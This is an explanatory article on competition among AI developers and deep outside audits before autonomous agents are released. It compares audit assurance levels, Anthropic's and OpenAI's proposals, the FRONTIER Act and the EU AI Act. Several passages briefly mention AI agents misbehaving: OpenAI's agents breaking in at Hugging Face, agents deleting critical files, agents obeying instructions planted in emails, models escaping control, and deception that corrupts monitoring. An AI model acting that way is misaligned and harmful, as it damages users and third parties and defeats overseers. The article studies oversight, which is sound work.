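# Competition between AI developers and deep audits before autonomous agents are released

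## Autonomous agents, deep audits and the decision to release

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software, accounts or machines without a person approving each step. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies build such agents and compete to release each new generation first. A thorough outside check of an agent, and of the company behind it, takes at least weeks and can take many months. Finishing the check before the agent goes on sale therefore requires the company to wait, possibly while its rivals go ahead. Governments, developers and researchers disagree about whether companies should have to wait, and for what.

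### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent runs the same sort of language model in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and a set of tools. The model selects an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. The loop repeats until the task is complete or something stops it. Autonomy is the extent to which the loop runs without a person's approval. For example, one purchasing agent may need approval for every payment, while another built on the same model needs it only for payments above $200.

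Suppose a user gives an agent access to an email account and a payment card and asks it to move a flight. The agent searches the inbox for the booking, logs in to the airline's site, compares fares, pays the change fee and writes to the hotel about the new arrival date. If it gets the date wrong, the money has been spent and the hotel may have let the room to someone else, whereas a chatbot making the same mistake would only have shown the user a wrong date. An attacker can also send an email containing instructions that the model then follows as though the user had written them.

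In industry, the stakes are often higher and the people harmed are further away. For example, an agent that maintains an appointment system for medical clinics might read an error report, edit the code, run some tests and put the change on the live servers. A bad edit can take the system down or wipe its records before any engineer has reviewed the change.

Several parties have an interest in how these agents behave. The developer trains the model the agent runs on. The seller, usually the developer, charges for the agent. The firm that runs the appointment system is a business customer, and the engineer who gives the agent its task is a user. The patient who loses an appointment is a third party, someone who neither sells nor uses the agent but can be harmed by it. The hotel in the flight example is also a third party.

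### From a trained model to a public release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, saving copies called checkpoints along the way. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Staff often start testing a promising checkpoint and using it to write code or run experiments long before the public sees it. Later the developer picks a launch candidate, adds safeguards such as filters and monitoring, runs its last evaluations, and writes a system card, the public document that describes the model's properties and risks. Executives then decide whether to release it. The product keeps changing after release as the developer adds a tool, loosens a filter or swaps in an updated model.

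An outside check can come before internal use, before release or after release. For years, most came just before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, points out that such late testing can miss some of the worst risks because they may arise during internal use. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the recent break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

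Outside checks on AI developers' internal use of agents are new. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, ran a pilot on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Those agents were already in use, so a check before internal use would have to happen earlier, at the first checkpoint that staff want to work with.

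Outside assessment before release has a longer record. OpenAI reported in a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

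An outsider can still test after the fact whether a developer judged its own risks correctly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Such a finding can correct the next decision, but it came almost four months too late to affect the decision under review.

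### Evaluations, red teams and audits

People use the terms for outside checks loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related approaches, though they can establish rather different things.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might build a thousand inboxes, hide a fraudulent invoice in each, and count how often the agent pays. The result applies to one model under test conditions. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend.

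In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and look for any way to make the system fail. Finding one proves that a weakness exists, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because the testers may just have lacked skill or time.

A compliance audit checks a company against a predefined list of requirements, such as the ISO 27001 standard for information security. A company can pass with a serious weakness if the list doesn't cover it.

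A deep audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims, systems and practices that uses non-public information. It may include all of the other exercises. For the email agent, a deep auditor could run the model with its filters switched off, read reports of earlier incidents, and ask the staff who approved the launch whether anyone had objected. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third-party assessment" much more narrowly, to mean model evaluations that confirm or add evidence to safety claims.

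The case for letting outsiders see confidential material is that a developer cannot simply publish it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with deep access can study it and publish reasoned conclusions instead. Anthropic says these evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company under review.

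### Frontier AI auditing and its four assurance levels

The most detailed proposal for deep audits comes from a group around Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Brundage founded AVERI, an institute that campaigns for independent safety audits of the leading developers (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such auditing as independent outsiders verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have both practical experience and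 an interest in the outcome.

The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as an agent permanently deleting critical files, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. They argue that an accurate, favourable report on the flagship product can still mislead if the developer also runs an internal tool with wider permissions that nobody outside has examined. They call mistaking the part the auditor saw for the whole an "abstraction error".

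Because no audit rules out every such error, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. In the table, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

| Level | Length of the work | What the auditor sees | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through its ordinary interface, with filters on or off; chains of thought; an organisation chart; written company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
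| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; full safety cases; past incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models, including their weights (the numbers that training produces); training data; internal safety communications; anything else the auditor asks for | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
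| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections of hardware and unannounced visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The main difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and might typically conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns a sample of the company's evaluations and confirms that the audited model is the one customers get. Audits at both levels are better at catching mistakes than lies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are for readers who suspect the company of lying, and Brundage and colleagues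 compare AAL-4, the highest level, to the verification of arms-control treaties.

Their recommendation is more modest. They propose AAL-1 as the floor for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that this second group could include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best then available. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year, all with "very high uncertainty". In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at that point, but thought both might be achievable during 2027 with heavy investment. Audits at the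 time were mostly at or below AAL-1, and outside testers rarely had more than a few weeks, often only days.

Access has widened since. In October, Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR evaluators had access comparable to an employee's and could publish without an Anthropic veto. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work inside the company. The terms vary a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months on training, evaluations and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to assess only the quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level"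 access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

Giving an auditor deep access also does not guarantee that the public learns much. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data and was free to state its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of the evidence behind its conclusions, though they are given a description of what was redacted.

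### Depth, timing and the power to stop a release

An audit's depth is how much the auditor sees. In much of the public argument, people conflate depth with when the audit takes place and what happens if the result is bad, which are separate questions.

Regular audits happen on a schedule, such as once a year, whether or not a release is due, while other reviews are prompted by an event, such as a launch or a serious incident. Brundage and colleagues want to combine deep reviews once or twice a year of things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, with extra reviews after major events and automated monitoring of whatever changes from day to day.

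A release gate is a rule, set by law or by a company's own policy, that forbids the release of an agent or model until it has passed a stated check. The check may be shallow, such as an automated test that takes an afternoon. Even a deep audit cannot stop a release if no gate depends on its result. An AAL-2 auditor might report only that the company followed its own release gate, leaving the company to decide what the gate requires. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluators working inside a developer may achieve little if their findings do not influence its decisions.

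An audit can take longer than the delay it causes. Months of AAL-2 work would delay a launch by months if the auditor started only once the launch candidate was ready and had to finish before the launch. An auditor who had already spent two years inside the company might need to examine only what was new. A yearly audit need not delay any launch if the company can release agents without waiting for it, but a dangerous agent could then be on sale for most of a year before the auditor examined it.

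The dispute is about which combination to choose. Some would require the most capable agents to pass a deep audit before release. Others want deep audits at regular intervals while releases go ahead. A third camp would keep checks voluntary and rely on customers, insurers, courts and developers' concern for their reputations to deter carelessness. Their disagreement depends on four questions of fact. Does competition lead developers to cut their safety checks short? When an agent causes harm, does the seller pay for it, or do customers and third parties? Would a deep audit find the failures that matter? What would users, developers and the public lose while waiting for one?

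## The case for an audit that can block a release

Supporters of audits that can block a release argue that agents can do permanent harm after release, and that developers have too much at stake in a launch to judge whether it is safe. They say a rule that binds every developer would keep careful ones from losing business to careless ones, but that developers would take it seriously only if someone could block a release.

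### Harm that a recall cannot undo

Software companies usually release a product, find its faults and send out a fix. This is reasonable for an agent that sometimes books the wrong hotel, but it works badly when the harm is complete before anyone notices, as when an agent wipes a clinic's records along with the backups. It also fails if the developer has published the model's weights, because people who have downloaded them can keep running the model after the developer withdraws it. Anthropic (2026) limits the Advanced AI Framework, its June proposal for regulating developers, to risks it considers severe and hard to reverse: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make any of the other risks worse.

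Recalling an agent stops further use, but it does not restore deleted records or recover a stolen copy of the weights. These limits remain even though, as opponents can point out, most commercial agents run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can switch them off. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department has already forced such a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic pull its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

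A harder objection is that release may be the wrong point at which to require an audit, because a rule about public release would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants governments to be able to block dangerous training and internal use too. Lifland (2026) quotes and supports this position in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Giving governments that power would answer the objection, but it would also involve a regulator in a company's everyday research.

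### A developer judging its own agent

The company that will earn money from an agent employs the people who decide whether it is safe enough to sell. This matters even if they are honest, because test results are often ambiguous and a team facing a launch date has a reason to read them generously. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei himself has warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

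An outside auditor can have the same conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays it. A developer that dislikes strict auditors can hire a lenient one next time. Anthropic's framework calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests several remedies. Evaluators would have to certify that they have no financial interest in the developer. A common industry fund could pay them, and a government agency could rate their work and assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random. Random assignment would be the strongest remedy because it takes the choice away from the developer, but the framework presents it only as an option for governments.

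Developers also know far more about their models than any outsider. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. The usual answer is to give the auditor access. Under the framework, an evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and system cards, use its most capable models and get reasonable answers to relevant questions. This access looks closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2 on the scale Brundage and colleagues proposed, since the evaluator would have no stated right to check the answers against training logs or interview staff. Even a proposal for blocking dangerous models may therefore not involve a very deep audit.

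### One rule for every rival

Suppose two companies each have an agent ready on 1 March, and an outside audit takes six weeks. If only one waits for the audit, its rival has the market to itself until mid-April and may sign customers who never switch. If the law makes both wait, neither gets a head start. A company could therefore sensibly support a law requiring the audit even if it would refuse to wait for one alone.

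This works only if the law applies to the rivals that matter. An American audit requirement would not bind a Chinese developer selling elsewhere, or remove Chinese model weights that people have already downloaded. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions (discussed in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China. The two are partly talking about different delays. The lead might be long enough for an audit of several weeks, but it would not be long enough to hold back every advanced agent until researchers have solved alignment.

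Even among American companies, an audit rule can have unequal effects, because an audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The framework addresses this by exempting smaller companies. It covers a developer only if its models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and it either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. That protects start-ups, but it would also exempt a small firm that turned someone else's powerful model into a reckless agent. The thresholds also do not solve the shortage of qualified auditors. If two developers need the same team, one has to wait longer.

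### The power to refuse

A disclosure law makes a developer describe its risks but may not make it reduce them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer could do both and still release an agent that its own safety staff considered dangerous, if its framework allowed the release. Amodei supported disclosure laws in 2025 because he thought the risks were still too unclear to regulate well. By June 2026 he thought they were clear enough for binding rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the power to block a release as the sharp difference between Anthropic's proposal and OpenAI's, which would not give the evaluator that power.

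The main objection is that governments can abuse the power to block a release. An administration could hold up the product of a company it disliked, or let a favoured company through. Officials could also threaten a delay to win unrelated concessions. The framework offers three protections against this. The agency might have to go to court for any remedy. It could act only on listed violations, rather than on its own view of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer that thought its model had been treated differently would have a fast appeal.

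Supporters can add that the US government can already stop a model, as it showed in June. Their complaint is that it had no playbook for doing so, as the title of Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that a formal procedure, open to quick challenge in court, would be much better than another improvised withdrawal. This is a good answer to people who think that rejecting such a procedure would keep the government out. It is less convincing as a reason to expect restraint, because a government that gained a formal procedure might also keep the option of improvising. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has said the company's own draft bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place.

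### What the proposals would require

The leading proposals differ most over whether an agent stays off the market until someone approves it or goes on sale unless someone blocks it.

| Scheme | Scope | Standard | Auditor | Timing | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Developers above 10²⁵ training operations that also exceed a revenue or research-spending threshold | Complete reports, a proper outside evaluation, and no significant risk of catastrophe in four areas | At least one independent evaluator, perhaps licensed | Risk reports at least every six months | A government agency, possibly only through a court |
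| Draft bill linked to Anthropic, October 2026 | Developers above 10²⁵ operations, in two tiers | No foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | Every 180 days | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Four-part regime | The ten to twelve largest developers | A safety case that meets an official risk limit | An independent body | Before release | A regulator |
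| Senate bill, 2025 | Developers of systems above 10²⁶ operations | Taking part in federal testing; no pass mark | The Department of Energy | Before deployment | The ban applies to developers that do not take part |
| EU AI Act | Providers of systems for listed high-risk uses, and of AI safety parts in some products | Legal requirements on risk, data, records, oversight, accuracy and security | Usually the provider itself | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | An outside body where the law requires one; national authorities after sale |

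Amodei wants advanced AI models to be tested and audited in the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft safety, with a power to block or reverse a model's release. A manufacturer must show the FAA that a new airliner design meets published standards before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA can also ground an aircraft already in service, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes. The 737 MAX also shows a risk in copying the FAA, which had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work.

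Anthropic's framework is looser than the aviation comparison suggests. A developer would publish a system card when it released a significantly more capable model, and a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator would regularly publish a review of the latest risk report. The government agency would then look for any of four violations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required documents.
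- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's models, as deployed and with their safeguards working, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

If the agency found a problem, it could seek a fine or stop the developer from releasing further covered models until the developer fixed it. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

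This sequence does not require a developer to wait for the evaluator before releasing a particular agent. The developer could launch the agent in January, read the evaluator's criticism in April and face a ban on its next model in May. This is a regular audit with a power to intervene afterwards, and an airliner could not enter service on those terms. Anthropic presents its enforcement ideas as a range of options, and its summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says policymakers could start with a lighter approach and adapt it later.

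The October draft bill would make intervention harder. Politico published the 37-page bill on 16 October. It never mentions Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but Cimino has since confirmed that the company wrote it to translate the framework's ideas into legislative language. To justify intervention, a risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, initially for 45 days.

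Safety advocates objected to almost every stage of this. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The court would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin also thought the bill would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a model, because state courts could no longer do so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Hashim found some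 parts better than the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security and on models that escape containment.

Cimino defended the court route by comparing it to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that ordinary workplace hazards do not include permanent loss of control. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. The word "imminent" seems to be the bigger obstacle for a release gate. Before an agent has customers, Commerce would have little to show a court except test results, and it might struggle to prove from those that a disaster was imminent.

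Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, and Amodei has moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes legislation based on five principles, including mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee, so their audits would go much deeper than those described in the June framework. Developers would also have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. However, the proposal does not include a bill or specify how long a regulator would have to decide.

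Some advocates want California to be the first to adopt a stricter regime, with a safety standard set from outside the company, an independent audit before release, a regulator that can refuse the release, and incident reporting afterwards. It would begin with developers that spend at least about $10 billion a year on AI research, and expand if a smaller company produced a comparably dangerous model. The auditor would examine the whole product, including the tools and software that turn a model into an agent. The developer would have to present a safety case, and a weak one would delay the launch until the developer improved it. Unlike Anthropic's framework, this regime would bar release until the audit was complete. It sets no deadline for the auditor or the regulator, so a slow decision would have the same effect as a refusal.

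In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part and gave the department the information it asked for. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. A company earning $10 billion a year from its agents, or about $27 million a day, might decide to pay the minimum fine, which would be less than 4% of that revenue. The bill also sets no score that a system must reach, so a developer that co-operated fully would meet the bill's condition for deployment even if the results were alarming. The department would, however, have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

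None of the American proposals is law. Stanton says AI legislation in Congress is largely stalled, but Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill.

### The EU's conformity assessment

The conformity assessment in the European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a release gate in existing law. Before putting a high-risk AI system on the market, a provider must establish that the system meets the Act's requirements for risk management, training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark also used on toys and electrical goods, and in most cases registers the system in an EU database. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which could matter a lot for agents that gain new tools every few weeks.

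For most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, credit scoring and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The main exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider needs an outside organisation, known as a notified body, if it has not fully applied the official technical standards or if none exist. AI that serves as a safety part in a product such as a lift follows that product's existing approval procedure, which often involves a notified body. A notified body can refuse to issue a certificate. When the provider does its own assessment, nobody outside the company has to approve the system before it is sold, although national authorities can later order it off the market.

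The Act has no separate category for agents and classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk, while one that changes flights and pays for hotels generally is not, even if it runs on the same model and has far more freedom to act. An employer that repurposed a general agent to rank applicants could become subject to the provider's duties. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have other obligations, including testing and incident reporting, but do not need permission to release a model.

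The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legislators delayed the rules because Europe's standards organisations had not finished the technical standards setting out how companies could comply, and because several member states were late in appointing the authorities and assessment bodies.

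### Judging safety without an agreed standard

The European delay gives opponents of a release gate one of their best arguments. An aircraft inspector can compare a wing with a published strength requirement, but nobody has an equivalent figure for how likely an agent may be to deceive its users or help an attacker. The Institute for Security and Technology, writing about OpenAI's proposal, found that most of what such a system would need does not exist yet, including definitions of the thresholds and organisations able to assess them. Anthropic also accepts that there is no mature field of independent evaluators. Without a standard, a regulator with the power to block releases might refuse all of them, or approve whichever company argued best.

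Supporters reply that aviation, medicine and nuclear power did not begin with mature safety science either. Regulators demanded evidence, and companies that wanted approval paid to develop ways of producing it. Europe's experience suggests that this may not happen automatically. The Act gave companies and standards organisations a fixed date, but legislators postponed it as it approached. A safety case avoids part of this problem because the developer must propose and defend its own evidence. Someone still has to decide what probability of each harm is acceptable, and no government has settled on a figure for agents.

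Amodei wants a well-defined process that would prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He would still give governments the power to block releases, because he considers that better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

The missing standard matters less if release depends on whether an agent has had a proper audit, rather than on how dangerous it is. A regulator can already determine whether an audit took place, whether the auditor owned shares in the developer and how long it had to do the work. Three of the four violations in Anthropic's framework can be checked in this way, and only the fourth requires a judgement about how dangerous the models are. A law could therefore block the release of any agent that had not had a proper audit,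 and add a limit on risk once researchers could measure it well enough. The October draft would prevent this because, as Hashim points out, it would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

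## The case for regular audits that do not hold up releases

Supporters of regular audits agree that outsiders should examine AI developers closely, but they do not want each release to wait for the result. They argue that models change too often to audit each one in full. If a developer updated its agent every six weeks, customers would be using a newer version before a months-long AAL-2 audit of the old one finished.

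A developer's procedures change more slowly than its models, so most findings from a yearly audit will still apply several releases later. The auditor can check how the developer tests its models, who can object to a launch, and how it protects its model weights. Food inspectors similarly examine a bakery's kitchen rather than every loaf.

Regular audits can also cover what happens between releases. OpenAI argues in its blueprint for federal regulation, published on 2 June 2026, that evaluations triggered by a release may not show governments how capabilities are developing. It wants periodic assessments that also cover internal use, security and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, an auditor on a regular visit to OpenAI might have examined how well the company isolated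 its tests.

Under this approach, the government can still stop a model, but only when a catastrophe looks imminent. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, promises to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, stresses clear rules for developers and a focus on the largest ones.

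### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI wants Congress to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Some developers already voluntarily let CAISI test models before release. Under OpenAI's proposal, Congress would first give CAISI permanent legal status, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the law would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release.

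Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would test a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed the deadline set by Congress, whether from a lack of staff or hardware or for any other reason, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI does not specify how many days CAISI should have or how large a change to a model should trigger a new evaluation.

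Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed the safety rules, including their own published frameworks. Developers above a certain level of capability would undergo the periodic technical assessments as well, carried out by CAISI-certified organisations. The federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

OpenAI objects to giving a government agency the final say over releases, not to release gates as such. Its *AI policy window* describes a mandatory alignment evaluation introduced for its Astra model before wider internal use, and promises to slow or stop work on systems the company cannot make safe enough. OpenAI would rather have several sources of expertise than "a single institutional gatekeeper". But its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that CAISI could help prevent harm before it occurs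 instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. These positions are in tension, because if CAISI can only publish its concerns, it prevents harm only when the developer acts on them.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the evaluation would bind developers only if CAISI could finish it on time. Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI has two teams, each of which needs the full 30 days to evaluate one model. If five developers submit models on 1 March, CAISI finishes two evaluations, and the other three models can go on sale on 31 March without one. The check is weakest when the most new models arrive at once, and a developer that wanted to avoid it could submit its model in a busy month.

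More money would help, but CAISI would have to spend much of it on people. The Institute thinks the computing power for evaluations is fairly cheap, but experts who could work for a leading developer are expensive. It suggests that CAISI could get a limited extension if it misses a deadline, instead of the developer automatically getting permission to release the model. This seems a sensible compromise, because a slow agency still could not hold back a model indefinitely.

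OpenAI's blueprint gives developers one reason to wait for a delayed evaluation. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that released a model without one could lose government customers. That risk would matter much less to a company selling consumers an agent that books travel.

The Institute also questions the annual audit. An auditor who checks whether a developer has followed its own framework does not necessarily check whether its public reports are complete, or whether it had good reason to redact them. There are only about five leading developers, so the government might be able to assess them itself faster than it could build an industry of certified private auditors.

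In September, after OpenAI published its proposal, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including the bill's requirement for independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment.

### Who would owe what under the FRONTIER Act

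The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would turn much of this approach into law. A developer's duties would depend on its size:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning.
- A large frontier developer has also had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
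- A very large frontier developer has had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If researchers learned to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover that model.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report would describe the model's intended uses, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and how much outsiders took part in those assessments. A developer would also have 72 hours to tell Commerce about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model.

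A large developer would also have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each year it would hire an independent auditor to check whether it had substantially complied. The audit could be quite deep, because the auditor could read unredacted records and question staff. But the auditor would not judge the framework itself, so the audit's value would depend heavily on the minimum requirements that Commerce set for frameworks.

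Only the very large developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor licensed by Commerce, to assess on a continuing basis whether their framework was good enough. The IVO would cover internal use as well as public releases, and would report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that was adequate. The bill does not clearly require the developer to adopt the recommendations, though Commerce would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

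The IVO would judge the developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could allow a lot of risk. For example, suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the model would pass on a simple calculation. Many people would not accept a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that size. An auditor would also have no reliable way to estimate either the benefits or the risk.

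### Emergency orders and penalties

If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral. An emergency order could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, so it could stop an agent that had not yet gone on sale.

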